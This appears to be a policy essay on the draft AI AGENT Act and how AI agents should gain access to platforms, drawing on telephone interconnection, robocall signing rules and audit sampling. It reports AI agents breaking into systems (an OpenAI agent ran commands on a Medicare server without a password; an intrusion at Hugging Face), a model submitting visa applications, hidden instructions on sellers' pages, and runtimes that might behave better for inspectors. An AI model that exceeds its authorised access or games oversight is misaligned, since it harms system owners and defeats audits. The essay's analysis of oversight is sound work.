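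The draft AI AGENT Act differs most from the railroad rules in letting the gatekeeper write the security standards. Union Pacific had to carry chlorine because public agencies had already decided how to carry it safely. Under the draft, Amazon could write the standards that Perplexity's shopping agent had to meet. Publishing the standards would make self-serving ones easier to notice, but on appeal the FTC may overrule a refusal only if it was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a start-up could lose its customers before winning its appeal.

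### Objections to the draft

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) that nobody yet has the technology to govern agents in this way. She says the draft would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, a switch that lets a user withdraw consent, and better security controls than now exist. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to any one of them.

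Goodman's objection is partly too pessimistic. The draft requires records of an agent's actions but not its reasons, and runtimes can already log tool calls. Users can already revoke tokens, though revocation sometimes takes effect late. The objection is much stronger against the duty of loyalty. A log may show that an agent booked a $240 hotel room, but not whether it chose the room because the user would like it or because the hotel paid a commission. As Goodman points out, an honest mistake about what someone wants can be hard to distinguish from self-dealing.

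An inspector could look for disloyalty across many tasks. Suppose an agent books hotels for 1,000 test customers, then for 1,000 more with the same requests after one hotel chain begins paying it a commission. If the chain's share of bookings rises from 20% to 35% while prices and rooms stay the same, the commission is the likely cause. The test would be weak evidence that any single booking was disloyal, but good evidence of a pattern of violations, which the draft requires before it holds the agent's provider responsible.

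Goodman thinks the lack of technology can be overcome if the government can advance auditing. The draft's timetable makes that difficult. Platforms must publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology has 180 days to identify suitable protocols. The Act also takes effect after a year at the latest, even if the FTC has not finished its regulations. The railroads' experience suggests setting standards before imposing duties. For example, the Act could delay the duty to admit agents to shops until a security standard for shopping agents exists.

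She also worries that an administration could use FTC registration to punish an agent company it disliked. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies such as the FTC. Private certifiers would be only a partial safeguard, because the FTC decides which certifiers to recognise.

Platforms also object on security grounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists among the bill's open questions how much compulsory access would expand a platform's "attack surface", the points where an intruder might get in. The firm also mentions the risk of hidden instructions on sellers' pages.

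A reasonable reply is that agents already use these platforms, often with their users' passwords. The bill would give agents a separate means of access, through which a platform could require identification, limit permissions and block one agent without suspending the customer's account. This would address part of Amazon's complaint about Meta's agent, Muse, which Amazon accuses of storing customers' credentials.

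But the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling for Perplexity suggests that anti-hacking law won't stop such agents either. A platform might therefore have to build and secure an access point for registered agents while unregistered ones continued to come in through browsers. Registration also wouldn't stop agents that break in through software flaws, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July.

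Liability is a harder problem. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not say who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected. The bill allows fees in proportion to risk, so a platform could charge for some of that risk, but the platform would have to defend the amount, as Union Pacific did with its chlorine rates.

Penalties could also make platforms too willing to admit agents. The maximum penalty for a knowing violation of an FTC rule was just over $50,000 in 2025, and the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. A platform that wrongly shut out an agent with 10,000 users could in theory face a penalty of more than $500 million, although courts rarely impose the maximum. The draft sets no comparable penalty for admitting an agent the platform should have kept out.

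### Europe's integrity exception

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already requires some large companies to open their products to rival AI assistants. It applies to "gatekeepers", which in the DMA means only companies that the European Commission has designated because they run certain kinds of very large services. Under Article 6(7), the gatekeeper behind an operating system or virtual assistant must give rivals free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. According to ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, the Commission has applied this duty to Google's Android on the premise that rival AI services need its key capabilities to compete with Gemini. If Gemini can start a task in another app on the phone, a rival assistant should generally be able to as well.

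Article 6(7) has a safety exception that lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system, provided it justifies them as strictly necessary and proportionate. "Strictly necessary" is a harder test than the "reasonably necessary" standard in Warner's draft, and each measure has to meet it. Google could probably require a rival assistant to ask the user before reading the screen, if Gemini has to ask as well. Google would find it difficult to defend barring every rival from reading the screen while Gemini continued to do it.

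The DMA gives this access without requiring the registration or duties of loyalty in Warner's draft, though Europe's privacy law still applies to the rival assistant. A gatekeeper can also avoid sharing a feature by withholding it from its own services, because Article 6(7) covers only features that those services can use. In 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU, arguing that the DMA's interoperability rules could force it to compromise privacy and security. It released them on European iPhones the following spring.

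ICLE, a research centre sceptical of the DMA, points out that the law covers only the types of service it lists. A company that offers only an AI assistant is not covered unless the assistant counts as one of these, such as a search engine, browser or virtual assistant. ICLE thinks competition among AI services is strong enough that regulators should avoid intervening early. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic supports this view for models, but a company with an excellent model still needs permission from Apple or Google to use many features of a phone.

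### Three refusals

Suppose Warner's draft has become law and its rules are in force. An online shop with 80 million American customers has its own shopping agent and refuses three others.

The first agent belongs to a student who runs it on her laptop and has not registered. The shop can refuse it because the draft lets a platform reject any agent whose provider hasn't registered. If the FTC allows registration by self-attestation, she might be able to register in an afternoon. She could also let the agent use her browser without asking for access to the shop's interface.

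The second agent is registered but stores customers' passwords without encryption. This refusal probably stands too, provided the shop has filed a standard that requires encryption and reports its reasons. If the agent's maker encrypts the passwords on the ninth day and can prove it, the shop has to let the agent in. The refusal would be doubtful if the shop's own agent also stored passwords without encryption.

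A rival company makes the third agent, which is registered and meets every published standard. The shop refuses it because it skips sponsored products and sends too many price queries. The draft does not allow this refusal. Skipping advertisements is not one of its grounds for refusing an agent, and may be what the user wants. The shop may charge for excessive queries, but if the agent exceeds the limit by 3 million queries a day and each costs the shop $0.0002, the extra cost is $600 a day. A fee of $50,000 a day would amount to a refusal, and the rival could ask the FTC to review it.

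Without such a law, all three refusals would probably stand in the United States today, unless the rival could win a difficult antitrust case. Article 6(7) of the DMA wouldn't help the rival in any of the three cases, because it covers operating systems and virtual assistants but not shops. Under a rule like the one for railroads, the legality of the first refusal would depend on whether public safety rules required registration, and that of the second on whether they required encryption, regardless of what the shop had filed.

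## What telephone interconnection rules show

Under Warner's draft, a large shop could write the security standards that a rival's agent has to meet. American telephone companies had much the same power over other people's equipment for decades, until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took it away in stages. The FCC later made the companies lease parts of their networks to competitors, and it now makes them refuse calls from firms that don't act against robocalls. Probably no other industry has a longer record of being required both to serve others and to refuse them on the same network.

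### Outside equipment on AT&T's lines

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, banned any attachment "not furnished by the telephone company" and let the company cut off customers who used one. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, and the FCC ruled seven years later. It accepted that the cup did no physical damage, but upheld the ban because it found that the person at the other end might hear a fainter, less clear voice.

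The D.C. Circuit overturned this decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The judges noted that only the two people on the call could hear the difference. AT&T accepted that customers could seek the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, though this was just as likely to muffle the voice. The judges concluded that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

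In a footnote, the judges also objected that AT&T could sell its own devices until the FCC told it to stop, whereas a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. They wrote that this "seems inherently unfair", especially as the FCC had taken more than four years to decide after hearing the final arguments. The draft AI AGENT Act has a milder version of the problem, because a shop's own agent can keep working while a rejected rival appeals to the Federal Trade Commission, which has no deadline.

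AT&T then changed its tariff but kept banning devices that linked its network to other equipment. One was the Carterfone, which connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. Thomas Carter's company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. Carter sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC, which decided it in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968).

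AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the whole. It also feared that makers of outside equipment would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but would have let AT&T keep its general ban on outside equipment, because other devices might do serious damage. The Commission struck down the whole ban because it covered "harmless as well as harmful devices". AT&T could still block equipment that actually caused harm, and it could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved. Owners of outdated devices would then have to rebuild or stop using them.

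The Commission also held that the ban had been unlawful from the start. Whether AT&T knew that the Carterfone was harmless did not matter, because it had banned the device without regard to its effects. A similar rule would be useful against a connector company that refused a runtime without testing it and looked for a security flaw only after the runtime's maker complained.

AT&T's next tariff let customers attach outside equipment, but only through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. Only the company could provide equipment that sent control signals to the network, which according to the FCC included the ordinary dial telephone. The Cato Institute's *Deregulating Telecommunications* reports that the protective device often cost more than customers saved by buying from an independent manufacturer. An expensive compulsory security audit could put rival agents at the same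 disadvantage.

### Registration in place of AT&T's judgment

The FCC let the new tariff take effect without a formal investigation and replaced it only in 1975 and 1976, with a registration programme in Part 68 of its rules. A manufacturer registers a model of telephone by showing that it meets published technical criteria, and telephone companies must then let customers plug it in. The programme also covered equipment the telephone companies supplied themselves. According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000), the fundamental duty in Part 68 falls on the telephone companies, although the rules look like a set of duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer may ignore the criteria, but few people will buy a telephone they can't freely connect.

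AT&T's Bell System estimated that registration would cost it $94 million in the first year. An association of state regulators estimated that freer connection would cost consumers between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980, because profits on equipment helped keep home telephone service cheap. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit upheld the programme. It reasoned in part that the telephone companies had always said they supplied protective devices at cost, so they would not lose profits when customers no longer needed them. A dissenting judge thought the FCC had shown a "cavalier attitude" to household telephone bills.

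By 2000, the FCC could cite cheap telephones from many suppliers and new products such as computer modems as benefits of its rules. It was judging its own programme, but the companies subject to the rules largely agreed. When the FCC asked in 1999 whether it could abolish the technical criteria, both telephone companies and equipment makers wanted to keep them.

Part 68 is workable largely because it defines harm narrowly. It recognises only four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the telephone companies' equipment, faults in billing equipment, and worse service for people who aren't on the call. An engineer can test a telephone for each of these in a laboratory. The definition doesn't cover poor sound quality or harm to AT&T's commercial interests.

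A legislator could define the harm an agent does to a shop's computers in much the same way. The definition might include overloading the servers, corrupting records and getting around the limits on a token. An agent that passed tests for these harms would have a right to connect, and the shop could not turn it away for skipping advertisements.

However, this definition leaves out harm to the person who answers the telephone. A swindler who calls a pensioner on a registered telephone has done no "harm" under Part 68. The access rules could stay simple because safety meant the safety of the network, whereas most people who worry about AI agents worry about what agents do to people. A telephone also continues to behave much as it did when it was tested in the laboratory, but a runtime company can replace its agent's model overnight.

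The history of the criteria shows that it matters who writes them. In the 1970s hardly anyone outside the telephone companies understood how equipment affected the network, so the FCC based its first criteria largely on the companies' internal standards. The criteria grew to about 130 pages, and the FCC couldn't revise them fast enough, so it had to grant waivers for new technology, including the equipment for DSL, an early form of broadband. The FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) replaced most of the criteria with a few pages of principles and left the details to an industry council, which publishes criteria developed by accredited standards bodies. A manufacturer can now obtain a certificate from a private body or declare for itself that its product complies, and the FCC hears appeals.

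The FCC thought it could trust industry with this because telephone companies and manufacturers had become about equally strong in the standards bodies, and all of them needed a working network. That balance came after a quarter-century of competition. If a council for AI agents were set up next year, it might consist mainly of the companies with the largest runtimes. A regulator would do better to approve the first criteria itself, as the FCC did, and hand over the task once smaller companies have the expertise to object.

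Agents also lack a uniform network to connect to. When the FCC wrote rules in 1998 for connecting outside set-top boxes to cable television, it decided that it could not copy Part 68, because the telephone network had been close to a national monopoly with one set of standards, while cable systems differed considerably from one another. Banks, airlines and shops differ at least as much. The Model Context Protocol gives many connectors a common format for requests, but it doesn't specify what a bank should accept as proof of the customer's approval.

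The programme's disconnection rules would need very little change. The eCFR's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* lets a telephone company temporarily disconnect a customer's equipment if it harms the network or the company reasonably decides that harm is imminent. The company must warn the customer first if practicable, and otherwise notify them promptly. It must also give them a chance to fix the problem and tell them that they can complain to the FCC. A connector company could follow the same steps with a runtime whose agents an attacker had hijacked.

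### A decade in court over leased networks

Part 68 let customers choose their own telephones but left one company in control of the local network. Congress tried to change that in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Section 251 requires every carrier to connect its network with others, directly or indirectly, and every local carrier to let customers keep their numbers when they switch. It places the heaviest duties on incumbents, the companies that already ran the local networks. An incumbent must connect a rival at any technically feasible point, with quality at least equal to its own. It must also lease parts of its network separately (unbundling).

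Under Section 252, the two companies first try to negotiate. Between the 135th and the 160th day after the rival's request to negotiate, either can ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate. The commission has to decide within nine months of the rival's request. Other rivals can then adopt the terms of the approved agreement.

The FCC's first rules, issued in August 1996, listed the parts of their networks that incumbents had to lease and told states to base the prices on what an efficient modern network would cost instead of what the incumbent had spent. An appeals court suspended the pricing rules within months and struck them down in 1997. In *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court restored the FCC's authority over prices but rejected the list because the FCC hadn't properly considered whether rivals needed each part.

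The FCC issued a new list later that year to "remove uncertainty" about what incumbents had to lease. The D.C. Circuit rejected that list in May 2002, the same month the Supreme Court finally approved the pricing method. The FCC tried again in 2003, and the D.C. Circuit threw out much of that version in 2004. A fourth set of rules, released in February 2005, survived its court challenge in 2006, ten years after the Act. It ended incumbents' duty to lease the switches that most competitors for household customers relied on.

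By then many competitors had built their businesses on rules that no longer existed. In 2004 they served roughly 17 million lines over equipment leased from incumbents. One of these competitors was AT&T, which had spun off its local networks as separate companies in 1984. It stopped looking for new household customers in 2004, and the incumbent SBC bought it in 2005.

Detailed access rules may still be worthwhile despite these cases. Much of the litigation was about two vague words in the statute, which told the FCC to consider whether access was "necessary" and whether a refusal would "impair" a rival. Courts sent the list back because the FCC hadn't given those words enough meaning, so a more detailed statute might have led to fewer lawsuits. The companies also had billions of dollars at stake and would have challenged almost any rule that set their prices.

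The duty to connect networks held up much better than the duty to lease them. Companies argued for years about who should pay for certain calls, but they didn't seriously dispute that a customer of one network must be able to call a customer of another. The equivalent for AI agents is a duty to accept a rival's requests at an interface the gatekeeper already runs. Making an identity provider share its fraud scores or its customers' login histories would be more like the duty to lease. Someone would have to decide which data rivals need and set a price, and the gatekeeper could argue about both for years. A safety statute can leave out such sharing, because an agent doesn't need a gatekeeper's internal data to make a safe booking.

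The timetable in section 252 is too slow for agents. Products can rise as quickly as Codex did, so a rival might lose its customers to another product while it waited nine months for an arbitrator. The right to adopt an existing agreement, however, would suit a small developer well. A student can't negotiate with a bank, but she could accept the terms the bank has already given a large runtime company, unless they require a $200,000 audit.

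Under another useful FCC rule, an incumbent that says a connection would endanger its network must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the connection would do specific and significant harm. If a carrier has already made the same kind of connection successfully on similar equipment, that counts as substantial evidence that it is feasible. Under a similar rule for agents, a connector company that lets its own agent buy tickets through an interface would find it hard to claim that the interface can't handle purchases. "Clear and convincing" is probably too high a standard for agents, though. Telephone engineers had to worry about incompatible equipment, but an agent may face someone who is trying to corrupt it, and there may be no convincing proof of that danger until after a theft.

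### What a signed call proves

Part 68 does not cover harms such as robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice. Internet calling made robocalls very cheap and made it easy to show the recipient a false number. Congress responded in 2019 by requiring providers to use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for authenticating calls, on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021.

The provider that originates a call attaches a digital record of the number calling, the number called and the time, and signs it cryptographically. The provider at the other end checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer. The record also contains one of three levels of attestation:

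- **A, or full:** the provider knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the displayed number.
- **B, or partial:** the provider knows the customer but can't confirm the right to use the number.
- **C, or gateway:** the provider knows only where the call entered its network, for example from a foreign carrier.

None of these levels means that the provider vouches for what the caller will say. A scammer who rents a number in the name of a shell company can correctly receive level A.

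A provider can also assign the wrong level. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls, which displayed the number of a well-known local Democrat. Lingo Telecom, the provider that put the calls on the network, relied on its customer's assurance and signed nearly 4,000 of them with an A, although the caller had no right to the number. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to give an A only when it had supplied the number to the caller. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million.

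All of those signatures were genuine, so a carrier that checked them would have correctly learned that Lingo had signed the calls but would have been misled about who was calling. The main objection to any system of signatures, including signed requests from AI agents, is that the recipient learns who signed, but not whether the signer took any care or whether the person behind the request is honest.

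Supporters can fairly answer that a signature gives the authorities someone to penalise. Lingo could not easily deny its part in the calls. How much this deters providers depends on how often a false signature leads to a penalty. Lingo's settlement was about $250 for each call it had signed with an A, far more than a provider earns from a call. But if the FCC penalised only one false signature in 100,000 at that rate, the expected cost would be a quarter of a cent per call, and a careless provider might well accept that.

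An identity provider that vouches for an agent because the owner ticked a box is doing what Lingo did. A statute could adopt the three levels and state what the provider must check before using each one. The highest might mean that the provider has verified the person responsible for the agent and issued the credential itself. A lower one might mean only that the provider knows which company operates the runtime. A bank could require the highest level for a transfer, while a restaurant could accept any level for a table booking.

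The FCC is still trying to make the attestation levels for telephone calls reliable. Its fact sheet *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposes higher standards to make attestations "more trustworthy". The same package would require providers to block unsigned internet calls at every point along the route, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

There have so far been too many unsigned calls to block them all. TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, found that only around two-fifths of calls arrived with a signature in 2024. Calls lose their signatures when they cross older lines that don't use internet technology, so an unsigned call may well be legitimate. Blocking unsigned requests would be even less practical for websites dealing with AI agents. Only one of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* signed its requests, and an online shop that rejected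 all unsigned traffic would lose nearly all its customers.

### Removing providers from the database

The FCC's other main tool is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in April 2021. Every company that carries voice calls must file a plan there for dealing with illegal robocalls. A provider may accept calls directly from another provider only if the other provider is in the database. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts more than 11,000 filings, so thousands of companies must refuse calls that come directly from unlisted providers.

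The largest removals came in 2025. In December 2024 the FCC had told 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 companies, each of which had appeared in at least one investigation into the source of a suspicious call. On 25 August it removed more than 1,200 others for deficient filings, according to the FCC (2025). A removed company can return only if two FCC bureaus approve.

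The FCC has removed more providers in 2026, for different reasons. In March it removed the provider Belthrough, which had not dealt with suspected illegal traffic or cooperated with an investigation. It gave companies that took calls directly from Belthrough 30 days to stop, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). That month it also warned 35 companies about their filings. The FCC (2026) found that 14 of them neither corrected the filings nor explained themselves, and it removed them on 2 September (Sandberg, *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers!*, 2026).

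In November the FCC cut off eight providers that had ignored requests to help trace illegal calls. Providers must answer such requests within 24 hours, and other companies had two days to stop accepting the eight providers' traffic (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). Six days later the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American telephone numbers, citing both espionage and robocalls (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026). Once created, a registry of AI agents could also be put to uses beyond its original purpose.

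The number of robocalls has not clearly fallen. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020 and 50.5 billion in 2021, the year signing became mandatory and the database opened. It estimated 55 billion for 2023 and 52.8 billion for 2024. In late 2026, Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still put the number of illegal robocalls at billions a month.

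These figures don't show that the rules failed. YouMail's totals include legal calls, such as reminders from pharmacies. The sharp fall in 2020 came before either rule took effect, and the pandemic closed many call centres that year. Without the rules there might have been more robocalls, since automated calling kept getting cheaper. No comparable country has the same callers but lacks a database, so this can't be tested by comparison.

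The number of removals is no better evidence of success, because it counts companies instead of calls. The large group removed in August 2025 had filed no robocall plan or an incomplete one, according to the order quoted in Cloud Communications Alliance's *DO NOT ACCEPT TRAFFIC LIST*. Some of these companies may have carried large numbers of illegal calls, and others hardly any calls at all. The 185 companies removed earlier that month are more promising to study, because investigators had already linked each one to a suspicious call.

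Even if a removal works as intended, its effect could be too small to notice in national totals. Suppose the companies removed in 2025 had carried 5% of illegal robocalls and 80% of the blocked calls came back through other providers. The formula for a gate gives a reduction of 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. YouMail's total fell by about 4% between 2023 and 2024, before any of these removals, so a 1% change would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The FCC could learn more by checking how many of the removed companies' customers began calling through another provider within a month. A regulator of AI agents should collect similar data from the start.

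### A database for agents

AT&T's equipment bans and the early disputes over leased lines date from a time when the telephone network had few carriers, entry required a licence, every telephone had a number, and engineers had agreed on the technical standards. Cheap internet calling has since removed the first two of these advantages. The FCC's robocall database now has more than 11,000 filings, and the agency worries that bad actors can enter it, or re-enter after removal. Robocall enforcement is therefore the most realistic precedent for agents, but it has also achieved the least for the effort involved.

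Agents would be harder still to control this way. A call can reach a telephone only through the provider that serves its number, and that provider can refuse it. But an agent can open a shop's public website from any computer, and the shop can't easily tell that it isn't a person. Removing a runtime company from a registry would have an effect only at banks, shops and connectors that refused unregistered agents. Card payments are the closest match to the telephone network, because they have numbered accounts, agreed message formats and licensed banks. A rule like the FCC's would probably do more good there than on the open web.

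The database is also evidence against registration by self-attestation, which the draft AI AGENT Act might allow. The 2,411 providers that received warnings in December 2024 equal more than a fifth of today's filings. The FCC has since introduced annual recertification and a base fine of $10,000 for false or inaccurate information, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*. That fine would hurt a one-person company but barely affect a large fraud ring. Checking a random sample of new entries before they take effect would cost more, but the regulator wouldn't have to find and remove hundreds of bad filings years later.

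The FCC (2026) proposed in May to hold providers responsible for the companies whose calls they accept, by setting specific requirements for knowing these "upstream" providers. A similar rule for agents would require a connector company to investigate each runtime it served. That would strengthen the duty to refuse, but it would also give a cautious company a reason to drop every small runtime, since one bad customer could cost it more than it earns from fifty good ones. A fixed list of checks would help, because a connector company that had completed them and kept the records would not be liable if a runtime deceived it.

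Cutting off a provider also cuts off its honest customers. A bakery whose telephone company is removed from the database may have two days before other networks stop accepting its calls. The baker can take her number to another provider under section 251, but if a regulator shut down the company that runs her agent, she might lose the agent's permissions, records and links to her suppliers all at once. A law that lets a regulator remove runtime companies should require those companies to keep this information in a form that their customers can move.

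## Auditing gatekeepers and preventing abuse of their power

A regulator that can cut off a runtime company's access within days needs good evidence before it acts. Gatekeepers hold most of that evidence and have reasons to present it favourably. The regulator can also misuse its power, so a statute has to limit what officials may ask gatekeepers to do.

### How many log entries to inspect

Suppose an inspector draws entries at random from a runtime company's log and checks each one against the rules. If 1% of logged actions violate a rule, the chance that any one entry is clean is 0.99, and the chance that n entries are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, she needs:

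0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She must therefore inspect 299 entries, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes each. The size of the log hardly affects how many entries she needs, so 299 are enough whether a company makes 50,000 tool calls a day or 10 million.

A clean sample of about 300 entries gives the inspector 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, but at the larger company a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100,000 violations a day. The number of entries she needs is roughly three divided by the rate she wants to rule out, so about 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000 and 300,000 for one in 100,000. Sampling therefore works well for finding common failures, such as skipped approvals, but is likely to miss rare disasters.

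The auditor can learn much more about the most dangerous actions by sampling them separately. If only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a general sample of 299 will contain two or three of them, so she could draw a second sample of 299 from irreversible calls alone. She may also need larger samples because violations can be hard to recognise. If she spots only half of the violations she reads, she needs 598 entries instead of 299.

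When she finds violations, the sample can help set the fine. Six violations in 299 entries suggest a rate of about 2%, or 200,000 violations a day at the larger company. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. A regulator that fines per violation should use the low end, 70,000 violations a day, because the company would find it hard to dispute.

### Missing entries and rehearsed tests

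The calculation doesn't hold if the company chooses the sample, since it can pick clean entries, or if it leaves entries out of the log. Suppose 1% of actions are violations but the company omits nine-tenths of the violations. The inspector's chance of finding at least one violation in 299 entries falls from 95% to about 26%.

Audit logs can lose entries by accident. While splitting up one of its services in November 2025, OpenAI left out a setting that the new service needed to publish audit logs. For about three months, the log that business customers use to track changes to their accounts was missing entries, including records of changes to users and access keys. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI learned of the problem from customers in February 2026. It could rebuild some entries, but the details of who had made each change were permanently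 lost.

A tamper-evident log reveals changes to its entries but not calls that were never logged. An inspector can look for missing calls by comparing the runtime's log with a connector's, or by making test calls and checking that they were logged. If she makes 299 test calls through ordinary accounts and the log drops 1% of calls at random, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of hers missing. Some of the test calls must break the rules, because a company that deliberately drops only violations would otherwise pass. The fine for a missing entry should also be at least as large as the fine for the violation it might hide, or the company could save money by not logging violations.

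Tests of a gatekeeper's controls should be unannounced for a similar reason. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and a runtime could likewise apply stricter checks to an account identified as an inspector's. The regulator should choose the outside testers, even if the gatekeeper pays them, but it may struggle to find enough good ones. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that when Australia announced plans for independent checks of AI models in November 2026, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

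### Three months before Canberra knew

The Australian plans followed a breach that an inspector would probably have missed by sampling. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

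OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

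News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least another 29 to write to the agency, and the news then spent nine days inside the government. Requiring runtime operators to give notice within 24 hours of discovering an incident would have saved about four weeks. It would not have helped OpenAI discover the incident sooner, so operators should also be required to look for incidents. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI had also been slow to notice its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in July, learning of it only after the threat had been contained.

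Searching billions of runs for incidents would produce a huge number of false alarms, so a duty to search would be more practical if it covered only calls that leave the company's own network. The failed attempt on the first agency was a useful warning. A runtime rule that paused agents after such attempts might have stopped this one before it reached the Medicare portal, which would have been better than any notice afterward.

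Requiring the affected service to report would have changed less. The agent didn't use an account, so an identity provider would have had nothing to report, and Services Australia appears to have learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. A national contact point staffed around the clock could have saved most of the last nine days and warned the operators of the three other government systems the agent had accessed. Better powers to demand information would not necessarily have helped. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the federal auditor wanted companies to be required to tell the agency about any breach involving Medicare identifiers. OpenAI's review found no sign that its agent had reached credentials or personal information, so that requirement probably would not have applied.

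On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendations ask the government only to consider compulsory incident reporting within a time limit, and a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. As described, the offence would not cover a company that ran a dangerous agent on someone else's model. The AI researcher Toby Walsh favours criminal liability for the people in charge of AI companies because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

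Harsh penalties can also discourage reporting, because a company that expects to be prosecuted for what it finds has a reason not to look for problems. The Australian review therefore suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses. A sensible version would stop the regulator from using a promptly filed report as evidence against the company, but still let it punish conduct it can prove in other ways. A company that reported late would lose the protection.

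The United States requires AI companies to report some incidents, but it is unclear how binding the requirement is. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that all AI companies must report such incidents and fix the problem. Its statement did not mention penalties or enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

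### What the Federal Trade Commission can already do

The FTC, the main American consumer protection agency, can demand extensive documents and testimony from AI companies without a new AI law. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The subpoenas cover documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

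The inquiry relies on the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices, which would also cover many gatekeepers. A connector company that advertised a check on every tool call but checked only a tenth of them would be deceiving its customers. If it had promised nothing, the FTC would have to show that its conduct was unfair, which requires substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. A police force that receives a false tip from an agent would not easily qualify as a consumer harmed in this way.

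The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the act breaks an existing rule or order. Its power does not cover banks, which issue most payment cards, or the carrier services of common carriers. A law that made connector companies common carriers could therefore accidentally take them out of the FTC's reach. A modest statute could make the FTC's existing power more useful by requiring gatekeepers to publish an accurate description of their checks, since a false description would then be deceptive.

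The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. This makes coordination easier, but it adds to Goodman's worry that an administration could turn the agency against companies it dislikes.

### Operation Choke Point

American officials have already misused banks in this way. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point to fight consumer fraud by cutting the businesses behind it off from the payment system. Some of this work was easy to defend. In 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had let a payment processor take money from consumers for fraudulent merchants despite clear warning signs.

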